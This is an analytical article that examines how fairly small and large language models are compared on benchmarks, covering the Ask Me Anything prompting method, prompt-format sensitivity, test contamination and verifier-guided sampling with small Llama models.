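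The Amazon score is a bigger problem because its source is unclear. The paper attributes its classification baselines to Zhao and colleagues, but they did not test Amazon. Arora and colleagues may have run GPT-3 on it themselves, as they did for RealTimeQA, whose creators had published a score only for a later OpenAI model. Amazon is also the only benchmark whose prompts are missing from the paper's appendix.

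GPT-3's score of 41.9 on Amazon is suspiciously low. With three ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J scored 62.5 there, even though it was well behind GPT-3 on SST-2 and DBPedia and somewhat behind on AGNews. The most likely explanation is that GPT-3's prompt for Amazon worked badly. GPT-J leads in the averages only because of this one score, so the claim that it outperforms GPT-3 on average is very weakly supported.

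With Amazon left out and the calibrated score used for DBPedia, GPT-J still wins on 13 of the remaining 19 benchmarks, but most of those leads are too small to measure.

A difference in scoring put GPT-J at a disadvantage on classification. Zhao and colleagues used label scoring for GPT-3, while GPT-J had to write the category itself. GPT-J might have scored higher on DBPedia, AGNews and Amazon with label scoring.

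### GPT-J's weak starting point

Arora and colleagues report that AMA improves GPT-J's few-shot performance by 41% on average. This is the mean of 20 relative gains, and a few very low starting scores raise it substantially. CB rises from 25.0 to 83.9, a gain of 236%, and WSC rises by 113%. Without CB, the mean falls to 31%. The average absolute gain over all 20 benchmarks is 15.5 points.

With three demonstrations, GPT-J scored 36.5% on WSC, exactly what a model gets by answering "Yes" to all 104 items, so this baseline isn't really a measurement of ability. GPT-3 6.7B, which is about the same size, scored 67.3% with 32 demonstrations. AMA raises GPT-J to 77.9%, which is 41 points above its baseline but only 11 above GPT-3 6.7B.

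The same comparison is possible for all of SuperGLUE. The averages below use accuracy for every task except MultiRC, where they use F1.

| Model and prompting | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, 3 demonstrations | 56.7 |
| GPT-3 6.7B, 32 demonstrations | 67.2 |
| GPT-J, AMA | 73.4 |
| GPT-3 175B, 32 demonstrations | 77.3 |

AMA scores about 17 points above the first row but only six above the second. On BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, GPT-J with AMA scores below GPT-3 6.7B with ordinary prompting. Some of the difference between the first two rows may come from the models' different training text, or from OpenAI possibly using label scoring where GPT-J had to write its answers. Still, the comparison suggests that much of AMA's reported gain makes up for a poor baseline.

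The baseline also uses only three demonstrations per prompt, which is few compared with AMA. The printed chain for RTE has six demonstrations for rewriting a claim as a question and three for answering it, and AMA uses five chains on that task. Not all of these demonstrations are labelled RTE items, but AMA gives GPT-J far more solved examples than the baseline does.

Some of the baseline prompts are flawed. A demonstration in the DROP prompt gives a county's population by race, including 0.2% Asian, and asks what percentage was not Asian. The answer given is "unknown" instead of 99.8, which teaches the model to give up on the kind of calculation that DROP tests. In the BoolQ prompt, the demonstrations are answered "Yes" or "No", but the test question ends in "True or False?" This mismatch probably did little harm, since GPT-J's baseline on BoolQ is within a point of its AMA score.

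### The missing test: AMA on GPT-3

Testing whether AMA makes up for GPT-J's smaller size would require giving GPT-3 the same prompts. Arora and colleagues used the original 175B model through OpenAI's API for RealTimeQA, but they don't report any results for GPT-3 with AMA.

A small improvement in GPT-3's scores would greatly reduce the number of benchmarks GPT-J wins. If AMA raised GPT-3's score by one point on every benchmark, GPT-J would have nine wins and a tie. With a three-point gain, GPT-J would keep only five wins: Amazon, DROP, AGNews, WiC and ANLI round 2.

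A gain of that size is plausible. Calibration alone raised GPT-3 175B's scores by six to nine points when the prompt contained demonstrations. On WiC, GPT-3 was not far above chance, so it had plenty of room to improve. But a large model may be less sensitive to awkward prompts and so gain less from better ones. On SST-2, GPT-3 was already above 95% and could gain less than five points.

Cost partly excuses not running the test. OpenAI charged for every request, and DBPedia alone has 70,000 test items. But CB, COPA, RTE and WSC have only 537 items in total, and running AMA's chains on them would have taken roughly 4,500 requests. The results would have been noisy, but a gain of 10 or 20 points for GPT-3 would have been visible.

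One defence of the comparison is that Arora and colleagues were mainly asking whether people could get good results from a model they can run themselves. They mention users with private data or very large amounts of text, for whom a paid API or a 175B model is impractical. A published GPT-3 score is a reasonable target for these users, and not an easy one, since GPT-3 had up to 70 demonstrations. Arora and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept, and their abstract accurately identifies the baseline as "few-shot GPT3-175B".

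This defence works only for someone who can't use GPT-3. A hospital that has to keep its records in-house needs to know whether GPT-J is good enough, regardless of how well GPT-3 would do with better prompts. But someone choosing between the two models would use good prompts with either one, so they need GPT-3's score with AMA, which is missing. The defence also doesn't support the broader conclusion that readers may draw from the paper's emphasis on a model "30x smaller", that good prompting can replace 169 billion parameters.

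The weaker claim, that GPT-J can match GPT-3's published scores, is easier to defend. The StoryCloze and SST-2 test sets are large enough to show that any real difference is probably no more than about two points, but those for CB, WSC and RealTimeQA are too small to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction.

Arora and colleagues presented the paper orally at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference that listed it as a "top 25% paper". The abstract there still includes the count of 15 out of 20 and the claim that GPT-J outperforms GPT-3 on average.

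### Why GPT-J lost on five benchmarks

According to Arora and colleagues, AMA helps most when the input contains all the information needed for the answer, and less when the model has to rely on memorized knowledge. This fits the results on Natural Questions, which requires stored facts, and COPA, which requires common sense. It doesn't fit well with the results on three benchmarks that supply a passage. AMA raised GPT-J's score by only 0.7 points on BoolQ and 3.0 on MultiRC, and lowered it by 1.2 on ReCoRD.

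AMA barely changed the format of these three benchmarks. BoolQ items are already yes/no questions. For MultiRC, the printed AMA prompt and the baseline prompt both have the model judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and for ReCoRD both have it continue a news article. GPT-J improved only slightly when the format stayed nearly the same, and GPT-3 kept its lead, with two exceptions. On DROP, GPT-J gained 19 points, though the faulty demonstration in the baseline may explain part of that. SST-2 is the other exception, probably because of its demonstrations.

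The paper sorts GPT-J's remaining mistakes into three kinds and gives examples of each, but it doesn't report how many fall into each kind, so we can't tell which is most common.

Some answers fall outside the permitted set. For example, GPT-J gave "automobile" as a DBPedia category, and it answered "singer" instead of "artist" for a text about Patricia Bennett of the Chiffons. Label scoring would have ruled out both answers.

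Long or complicated inputs cause a different kind of mistake. In one ReCoRD item, someone called Rossello warns that an island could feel the wrath of something around noon on Wednesday, and the name of that something is left blank. GPT-J had to turn the sentence into a question about the missing name. Instead, it asked who had given the warning, and left the blank in place. The answer, Rossello, does not help fill the blank. A chain that starts with the wrong question can hardly recover, even if GPT-J answers that question well.

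Arora and colleagues report that the answer step also has trouble with passages longer than about six sentences, but their example is unconvincing. Asked in a DROP question which team scored first in an American football game, GPT-J answered "Patriots", and the passage describes the Patriots taking a 3–0 lead with a field goal. The paper lists "Dolphins" as the correct answer, so the error may be in the dataset or the paper.

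Missing knowledge is the hardest problem to solve by prompting. GPT-J answered "Fido" instead of "Spike" when a Natural Questions item asked for the name of the dog in *Tom and Jerry*. AMA has GPT-J write text before answering, but that text draws on the same unreliable knowledge. In the paper's example, GPT-J writes that lithium is the most common element in the periodic table. It still gets the answer right, because the question only asks for the main mineral in lithium batteries. AMA raises GPT-J from 13.7 to 19.6 on Natural Questions, but that is only slightly above the 17.0 that GPT-3 6.7B scored with ordinary prompting. Voting across prompt chains doesn't improve the result, since a single chain scores 19.7 on average.

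WebQuestions also tests stored facts, but GPT-J scored 44.1 on it, slightly higher than GPT-3. Arora and colleagues suggest that the questions are simple and that the answers were probably in GPT-J's training data. If so, writing down relevant text can help the model produce a fact that it has stored but wouldn't have produced directly, though not a fact that it never learned.

A model can also lack the everyday knowledge it needs to interpret a passage. One BoolQ passage describes a Philadelphia roll as sushi made with smoked salmon, and the question is whether the salmon is cooked. GPT-J answered "false", but the official answer is "true". Arora and colleagues attribute this to GPT-J not recognising that smoked food is cooked. But the smoked salmon in such rolls is usually cold-smoked, which leaves the fish essentially raw, so GPT-J's answer is defensible.

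On the Amazon benchmark, models of every size scored close to zero on one category, "Amazon Instant Video", which is hard to identify without knowing how the shop organises its products. Neither more parameters nor AMA helps with that. Arora and colleagues suggest letting the model look things up in a database or search engine. RealTimeQA gives some idea of the effect, because its prompts contain news articles that may include the answer. Without AMA, GPT-J scored 34.7 on RealTimeQA and GPT-3 scored 35.4, whereas they were 16 points apart on Natural Questions, where the prompts contain no supporting text.

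## The same prompts on GPT-J, BLOOM, OPT and T0

Arora and colleagues compared prompt formats on GPT-J before settling on AMA's design, so GPT-J's results against GPT-3 could depend heavily on how well the prompts suit that particular model. They also ran the prompts on 13 other open models. Three of the four model families gained 11 or 12 points on average, so the method works beyond GPT-J. But models with about 175 billion parameters gained too, and BLOOM-7.1B, which is slightly larger than GPT-J, beat GPT-3's published scores on only 5 of the 20 benchmarks.

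### Gains in 14 models

The wider test covered seven tasks: four in language understanding, two in inference and one in classification. The baseline was again a prompt with three demonstrations. AMA's score was the average of its individual prompt chains, without voting, so the gains below come from the prompts alone.

| Family | Sizes tested | Average gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
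| EleutherAI (GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX) | 125M, 1.3B, 6B, 20B | 11.0 | 24.4% |
| BLOOM | 560M, 1.7B, 7.1B, 176B | 11.0 | 23.4% |
| OPT | 125M, 1.3B, 6.7B, 13B, 175B | 11.9 | 22.7% |
| T0 | 3B | 2.9 | 8.3% |

The average gain across all models and tasks was 10.2 points, with a spread of ±6.1. The gain rose with model size and then levelled off, though Arora and colleagues note that they had few models of each size.

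A prompting method brings a small model closer to a large one only if the small model gains more:

$$\text{gap after} = \text{gap before} + \text{gain of large model} - \text{gain of small model}.$$

AMA seems to widen the gap between the smallest models and the 6B and 7B models, because the smallest gained least. Above that size the gains were similar, so the gap between a 6B and a 175B model would stay about the same.

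A separate measurement on RTE gave a similar result. Arora and colleagues computed the conditional entropy H(y|ŷ), the uncertainty left about the correct answer y once the model's answer ŷ is known. With two equally common answers, a model that guesses leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, one that is right 75% of the time leaves about 0.81, and a perfect one leaves none. In the EleutherAI and BLOOM families, AMA's chains left less uncertainty than ordinary prompts did, and larger models kept their usual advantage.

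Testing AMA on OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3, is the closest substitute for testing it on GPT-3 itself. If gains level off at large sizes, OPT-175B probably gained at least as much as the average model. GPT-3 would probably gain less over its published scores, since most of those already come from far more than three demonstrations. Still, a gain of a few points would erase most of GPT-J's wins.

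### BLOOM-7.1B against GPT-J and GPT-3

AMA raised BLOOM-7.1B's average over the 20 benchmarks by 13.9 points, from 45.1 to 59.0, compared with a gain of 15.5 points for GPT-J. That left BLOOM four points behind GPT-3's average of 63.0. Most of GPT-J's wins over GPT-3 were so narrow that a slightly weaker model loses them.

BLOOM's five wins over GPT-3 are on Amazon, DROP, WiC, AGNews and ANLI round 2, the same five benchmarks where GPT-J would still win if GPT-3 gained three points. Only the wins on WiC and DROP hold up well. GPT-3's Amazon score is suspiciously low, its calibrated AGNews score of 84.3 is above BLOOM's 81.7, and BLOOM's lead on ANLI is only 1.1 points on 1,000 items. The DROP score is also odd, because BLOOM scores 16 points above GPT-J there but trails it on 17 of the other 19 benchmarks.

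| Benchmark | GPT-J, 3 demonstrations | BLOOM-7.1B, 3 demonstrations | GPT-J, AMA | BLOOM-7.1B, AMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 50.7 | 72.3 | 83.9 | 70.5 |
| WSC | 36.5 | 63.5 | 77.9 | 64.4 |
| CB | 25.0 | 41.1 | 83.9 | 77.6 |
| BoolQ | 66.5 | 47.0 | 67.2 | 67.9 |
| DROP | 32.3 | 30.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| Average of all 20 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 63.9 | 59.0 |

The ranking of the two models often depends on the prompts. It reverses on 8 of the 20 benchmarks when AMA replaces ordinary prompting. Some of these reversals involve differences of less than a point, but BLOOM goes from 22 points ahead to 13 behind on DBPedia.

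On WSC, BLOOM's baseline score of 63.5 is the score for always answering "No", and GPT-J's 36.5 is the score for always answering "Yes", so the 27-point difference probably reflects only which word each model repeats. AMA then adds 41 points to GPT-J's score but gives BLOOM only one more correct answer. An average gain over tasks like this one therefore depends heavily on which answer each model repeated at baseline.

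BLOOM's lower scores under AMA have at least two plausible causes. Most of its training text isn't in English. The prompts may also suit GPT-J better, because Arora and colleagues developed them on it. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why T0 gained so little

T0's gain of 2.9 points comes from one model, the 3B version. Arora and colleagues suspect that training on prompts without demonstrations weakened T0's ability to learn from the demonstrations that AMA's prompt chains rely on.

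T0 does better with prompts like those it trained on. For each of four tasks, Arora and colleagues combined the answers to ten zero-shot prompts from the public collection that BigScience volunteers wrote.

| Prompts for T0 3B | CB | WiC | WSC | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience, average prompt | 45.4 | 50.7 | 65.1 | 64.6 | 56.5 |
| BigScience, majority vote | 60.7 | 50.5 | 68.3 | 60.6 | 60.0 |
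| BigScience, weak supervision | 60.7 | 50.8 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 62.6 |
| AMA, majority vote | 50.0 | 49.5 | 64.4 | 49.5 | 53.4 |
| AMA, weak supervision | 50.0 | 51.4 | 66.4 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

Even after weak supervision, AMA's prompts only match an average BigScience prompt. Combining the BigScience prompts adds about six points, though more than half of that gain comes from CB, which has 56 items.

Arora and colleagues wrote eight small tests of the steps in a chain, with 50 items each, to find out why models differ. The tests cover turning a statement into a question, writing possible answers, picking from a list and extracting a phrase from a text. T0 did badly where it had to write text of its own. The groups of models that scored higher overall also gained more from AMA.

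This fits the idea that a model must be able to write a sensible question before AMA can help it. But the comparison has only four groups, and three of them differ mainly in size, which could explain both the test scores and the gains. The list tests also use lenient scoring. Any option on the list counts as correct, so a model that labels a journal "film" gets full marks. These tests measure whether a model follows the format, which GPT-J struggled to do on DBPedia, but not whether it chooses the right option.

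T0 also shows that giving models identical prompts doesn't necessarily treat them equally. Using AMA's prompts for every model tests how well each one handles AMA. Someone choosing between models needs to know what each can do, and testing that requires putting the same effort into finding good prompts for each. Neither test works if the scoring favours one model.

### Answer format and scoring

Multiple-choice questions come in two common forms. The lettered form lists the options as A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities of the letters. The completion form leaves the list out and compares the probabilities of the full answers. Both forms use label scoring, but they can give very different results.

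*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collects published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With 25 demonstrations in each case, Llama 3 8B scores 60.2 in the completion form on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 78.6 in the lettered form in Meta's own documentation. Its lead over the older Llama 2 13B is less than 1 point in the completion form (60.2 to 59.4) and 11 points in the lettered form (78.6 to 67.6). Comparing Meta's score for Llama 3 8B with the leaderboard's score for Llama 2 13B would mix the two forms and give a lead of 19 points.

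No single form is fair to every model, because the lettered form underestimates weak models and the completion form underestimates strong ones. In Gu and colleagues' own tests of 15 models, the eight weakest scored close to chance on ARC-Challenge in the lettered form but above chance in the completion form. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 in the lettered form and 69.0 in the completion form.

A model can learn the lettered format during training. One 7B OLMo model stayed at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, although its score in the completion form was already rising before then. GPT-J trained on 402 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion, so a lettered test might have measured little in either model. The threshold surely varies with the model and its training text, however.

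OLMES, the standard Gu and colleagues propose, runs every model in both forms and keeps the better score. It also fixes the wording, the test items and five demonstrations per task, chosen so that no answer dominates. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this standard in its base-model tests. Keeping the better score slightly inflates the results of a model that only guesses, but with about 1,000 items the effect should be less than a point on average. A bigger limitation is that OLMES covers only multiple-choice tasks, while AMA mostly relies on free generation.

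Using the same demonstrations doesn't guarantee comparable scores. MMLU comes with five standard demonstrations for each subject, but Gu and colleagues report that published scores still disagree because evaluators format the prompts differently.

Answer format still matters for current models. *EduArt* (2026) tested models on art history and found that some scored over 94% on multiple-choice questions but below 25% when they had to complete a text. Writing an answer is harder than recognising one, so part of the drop comes from the task itself rather than the scoring. Two models with the same multiple-choice score could still differ widely on the other questions.

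### Punctuation and wording

Two prompts can ask for the same thing and differ only in capitals, spacing and separators:

```
Passage: The museum closes at six.
Answer:

PASSAGE - The museum closes at six. || ANSWER -
```

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much such details matter. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats, sampled ten for each of 53 tasks, and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. The median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest gap for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. Gaps persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning.

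Changing a prompt's format, even just its punctuation, can also reverse which of two models scores higher. Sclar and colleagues took cases where one model led by at least two points under one format and checked how often the other led by at least two points under a different format. This happened 14% of the time for Llama 2 13B and 70B, even though the larger model has five times as many parameters. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

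Using one fixed format for every model doesn't solve this. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's effect on one model is only weakly related to its effect on another, so any fixed format will favour some models by accident. HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, uses a single instruction template for each task, and Meta evaluated OPT with GPT-3's prompts. Both make the procedure consistent, but neither can show whether the models would rank the same with a different prompt.

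In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept about 200 versions per task. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, ranked first of 11 models on one task under one instruction and ninth under another that meant the same. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average score of one model in Google's Flan-T5 family by 28 points and raised a larger one's by 46.

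They propose different summaries for different users. A developer who will build one application can search for a good prompt, so the relevant figure is the model's best score over all prompts, M. Someone who wants a model to cope with whatever people type should look at the average, A. A combined score penalises a large difference between the two:

$$\text{combined} = M \times \bigl(1 - (M - A)\bigr).$$

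On a rhyming task, the 7B instruction-tuned Falcon model tied for the best maximum score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43 ≈ 0.32. More generally, models built on Meta's LLaMA did about as well as those built on T5 with their best prompts, but did worse with an average prompt. Which family is better on these tasks therefore depends on whether the user is willing to search for a good prompt.

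The highest score can overstate that prompt's accuracy, because each prompt was tested on only 100 items. If 240 prompts all had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 64% by luck. The real effect is smaller because prompts tested on the same items don't err independently, but Mizrahi and colleagues rightly advise checking the winning prompt on new items.

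Some of the apparent sensitivity is probably a scoring problem. When Sclar and colleagues tested OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 4% suggests that the scoring program failed to recognise most of the answers, or that the model did something other than choose a word. This can't explain all of the sensitivity, because their main results use label scoring, which always produces an allowed answer, and still show large gaps.

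Current models seem less erratic, though the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues found that reordering the demonstrations typically shifts a recent small model's accuracy by only a few points. A shift of that size would still be enough to decide most of GPT-J's wins over GPT-3.

### Prompts chosen with hidden labels

Researchers often try several prompts on hundreds of labelled items and report the best one, even though few-shot prompting is supposed to need only a few labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) asked how much of the reported performance depends on those extra labels.

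They tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of factual question. Each kind had five labelled examples and about 12 candidate prompts. To choose a prompt without further labels, they used cross-validation. They put four of the examples in the prompt, measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer for the fifth, repeated this with each example left out in turn, and averaged the results. They also tried a related method based on how well the model predicts each example from the earlier ones.

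Prompts chosen in these ways scored five to seven points below the best prompt. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one, and about a quarter of the time they scored around 13 points below average. Perez and colleagues also tried using up to 40 examples on the models up to 6.7B, but this didn't clearly help.

The most relevant finding for comparing model sizes is that a smaller model often beat a larger one when only the smaller model's prompt came from a search with extra labels. A researcher can unintentionally produce this effect by tuning the small model's prompt on a development set and copying the large model's score from elsewhere.

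The same problem affects training methods. ADAPET, a refinement of PET that also uses ALBERT, averaged 77.3 on SuperGLUE's development data, ahead of both PET and iPET. Its developers had used extra labels to decide when to stop training and how many words to mask. When Perez and colleagues made these two choices with only the 32 training examples, the average fell to between 73.0 and 73.4, about level with few-shot GPT-3 and below PET's 74.1. PET's design may have benefited from labels too, since Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone develops such elaborate methods without looking at results.

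By Perez and colleagues' definition, GPT-3's published scores also used extra labels, because OpenAI tuned the number of demonstrations on development data. AMA used extra labels too. Its weak supervision needs none, but Arora and colleagues chose the question format after comparing formats on labelled items from CB, RTE and WSC, and they used DBPedia and AGNews to show the value of the step that maps answers to categories. With AMA, GPT-J beat GPT-3 on all five benchmarks, but by less than three points on four of them. Half the advantage that Perez and colleagues measured from extra labels could account for those four wins.

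Prompts tuned on one model can also work less well on another. Perez and colleagues found that the best prompts for one GPT model worked reasonably well on models of similar size but less well on less similar ones. Running AMA's prompts unchanged on GPT-3 175B would be informative, but it might therefore understate how much AMA could help that model.

### Test items in the training text

A model that saw the test questions during training may have memorized the answers. In an extreme demonstration, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) overfitted a small GPT-2 to public benchmark data. That model scored 99.49 on a reading test from HELM's shorter version, while GPT-4o, the best model on the leaderboard, scored 80.40.

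Accidental overlap between test items and training text usually raises scores much less. OpenAI tried to remove its test items from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. It then flagged every test item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text. This flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, but GPT-3 mostly scored about the same on the unflagged items as on the full set.

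The reason is that a flagged item often overlaps only in its passage. On DROP, OpenAI flagged over 90% of the items, but in every case its researchers inspected, the training text contained the passage without the question and answer. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model, reports overlap with that model's training text for 3,013 of 3,270 items on BoolQ and 962 of 1,000 on the first round of ANLI, but only 15 of 56 on CB and 3 of 100 on COPA. One would expect high counts on reading tasks if the passages come from widely copied web pages.

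Comparing GPT-J with GPT-3 requires the same kind of count for the Pile, to show whether one model saw more of the test material in training than the other. The Pile does contain some test material. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search of the Pile and C4, another web collection, that found high overlap with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

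C4 is also the training text behind T0. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that between 1.9% and 24.9% of the target texts in the datasets it checked appear in C4 word for word. The T0 team checked C4 for the tasks held out of T0's training and concluded that those tasks had not leaked into it.

The versions of T0 were trained on different tasks, so their zero-shot scores are not always comparable. T0+ added datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, and T0++ also added the SuperGLUE tasks except RTE and CB. COPA and WSC therefore test T0 on tasks it was not trained on, but T0++ was trained on both.

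The cleanest way to test the effect of benchmark overlap is to remove it from the training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compared models trained with and without the documents that overlapped with benchmarks, and neither group had a consistent advantage. Overlapping text made up only a very small share of that training data, so the result suggests that accidental traces have little effect, but it doesn't cover a model that has seen a whole test set many times.

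### A checklist for a matched comparison

Running both models on the same items allows a more sensitive test than comparing two published averages. Only the items that exactly one model gets right can separate them. If the small model alone is right on b items and the large model alone on c, a common rule is to take the difference seriously when

$$|b - c| > 2\sqrt{b + c}.$$

This is roughly the McNemar test that Sclar and colleagues used. GPT-J's lead on RTE was five or six items. If one model was right and the other wrong on 60 items, the lead would have to be at least 16 to be statistically significant. The published scores for GPT-J and GPT-3 aren't enough to run the test, which requires both models' answers to each item.

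A matched comparison of a small and a large model should meet these conditions:

1. Run both models afresh, with the same prompting method and the same test items.
2. Give both the same number of solved examples, including those in every step of a prompt-chain.
3. Put equal effort into each model's prompts. Try at least ten formats per model, and report the average as well as the best.
4. Choose the best prompt on separate items, and count every labelled item that influenced the choice.
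5. Score both models by the same rule. On multiple-choice tasks, try the lettered and the completion form with each model.
6. Report what a model would score by always giving the same answer.
7. Check both training texts for the test items, and repeat the comparison on the items that appear in neither.
8. Publish each model's answer to every item.

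## Reasoning steps and repeated sampling: 1B and 3B models against a 405B model

A small model can also make up for its size by attempting the same problem many times, provided something picks out a good solution. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* that Llama 3.2 3B outscored Llama 3.1 405B this way on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The 405B model had one attempt at each problem, while a separate model helped choose among the 3B model's many attempts.

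### Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency

The methods behind this result at first helped large models more than small ones. Chain-of-thought prompting adds worked reasoning to the demonstrations in a prompt. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary demonstration gives only the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought demonstration first works out that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then tends to write similar steps before its own answer.

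Google's PaLM 540B set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, when its prompt included eight worked examples that spelled out the reasoning steps. The content and position of the steps seem to matter, since models did about as well as with ordinary prompting when they wrote a row of dots instead or gave their reasoning only after the answer. But the method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than with ordinary prompts.

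Self-consistency, introduced by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, has the model solve each problem several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and takes a majority vote on the final answers. Ask Me Anything votes over different prompts, whereas self-consistency votes over samples from one prompt. With 40 samples per problem, the largest model gained most:

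| Model | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 | 74.4 |

Voting widened the gap between the 20B and 540B models from 52 points to 67. With enough samples, voting returns the answer the model gives most often, so it helps only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. This is rarely the case for a model that solves 4% of the problems.

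Arora and colleagues tried self-consistency on GPT-J, with five samples per item. It scored 47.3 on RTE, about chance, compared with 75.1 for Ask Me Anything. The scores were 63.1 and 67.2 on BoolQ, and 33.4 and 37.8 on the first round of ANLI. GPT-J did better on RTE and BoolQ with three ordinary demonstrations (58.8 and 66.5), so asking it to reason probably lowered its scores on those two tasks.

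### Training small models to reason in steps

Small models got better at reasoning in steps through training. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) describes an early method, in which a large model writes out its reasoning and a small model is trained on the result. The paper suggests that this works because each task covers a narrow domain, and that it may not extend to tasks that need broad knowledge. A survey, *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023), reports that small models trained this way lost some of their ability on other tasks and still lagged behind large models where reasoning required a lot of knowledge.

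By 2025 even very small models could produce useful worked solutions. Llama 3.2 1B solves 26% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with one attempt at each. UL2, with 20 times as many parameters, solved 4% of the much easier GSM8K. Repeated sampling therefore builds on an ability that newer small models gained through training and that GPT-J lacked.

### Best-of-N and beam search

A model's probabilities are a poor guide to which of its sampled solutions is correct. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by the probability of each solution, adjusted for length, GSM8K accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. PaLM assigned about the same probability to correct and incorrect solutions.

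Liu and colleagues used process reward models as separate verifiers. These models score each step of a solution, and the study tested three ways of searching with them.

In best-of-N, the small model writes N complete solutions and the verifier scores each one. The final answer can come from the highest-scoring solution, or it can be the answer with the highest total score across all solutions that reach it. Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and two end in 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A majority vote picks 12, but summing the scores picks 15, by 1.7 to 0.8.

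Beam search uses the verifier while the model is still writing. With 16 beams and a width of four, the model writes 16 versions of the first step. The verifier keeps the best four, the model continues each of them in four ways, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. Weak solutions are dropped early, which leaves more compute for better ones. However, a verifier's mistake at an early step can remove the right approach altogether. A variant called diverse verifier tree search splits the beams into groups that search separately, so that they don't all follow the same approach.

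Liu and colleagues found that the best method depends on the model and the problem. They called a problem easy if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts, medium if it succeeded in 10% to 50%, and hard below that. For models under 7B, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. For the 72B model, best-of-N worked best at every difficulty level. Their "compute-optimal" scores use the method that works best for each model, verifier and difficulty.

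Verifiers also make mistakes. One problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. Guided by one 8B verifier, Llama 3.1 8B answered 660, which contains two sixes, and the verifier scored this conclusion 0.81. With a different 8B verifier, the same model found the right answer, 2220, and that conclusion also scored 0.81. On MATH-500, searching with some of the weaker verifiers did worse than a majority vote without a verifier.

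### Llama 3.2 3B and 1B against Llama 3.1 405B

AIME24, the second test, consists of 30 problems from a harder American school competition. The table converts the published percentages into problems solved.

| Model | MATH-500 | Solved (of 500) | AIME24 | Solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, one attempt | 71.4 | 357 | 23.3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, search | 75.6 | 378 | 30.0 | 9 |
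| Llama 3.2 1B, search | 66.2 | 331 | 16.7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, search with 512 samples | 72.2 | 361 | 10.0 | 3 |

The paper's title is based on the 1B model solving four more problems than the 405B model on MATH-500. The 1B model needed 512 samples per problem to do this, and with the same number of samples it solved four fewer problems than the 405B model on AIME24. These results suggest that the two models are about equal on MATH-500, and the 1B model may well be worse on harder problems.

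The 3B result is stronger, although its AIME24 lead is only two problems, which could easily be due to chance. By the rule of thumb for matched items, its 21-problem lead on MATH-500 is significant if there are at most 110 problems that only one of the two models solved. The published scores don't show that number. Another table in the paper lists a higher score for the 3B model, 78.2, without explaining the difference. With that score, the lead would be 34 problems and fairly secure.

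The choice of strategy may have inflated the small models' scores somewhat, because sorting problems by how often a model solves them requires the correct answers. In an earlier study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues guarded against this by choosing strategies on one half of the test questions and scoring them on the other. Liu and colleagues don't describe such a split. On a test with 30 problems, picking the best of several methods and verifiers after seeing the results could easily add a problem or two to the score.

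### What "a 1B model" includes

The 1B model solves 26.0% of the MATH-500 problems with one attempt, 39.0% with a majority vote, and 66.2% with verifier-guided search. The vote, which needs no other model, adds 65 solved problems, and the verifier adds another 136, about two thirds of the total gain. Without the verifier, the 1B model remains 32.4 percentage points below the 405B model's 71.4%.

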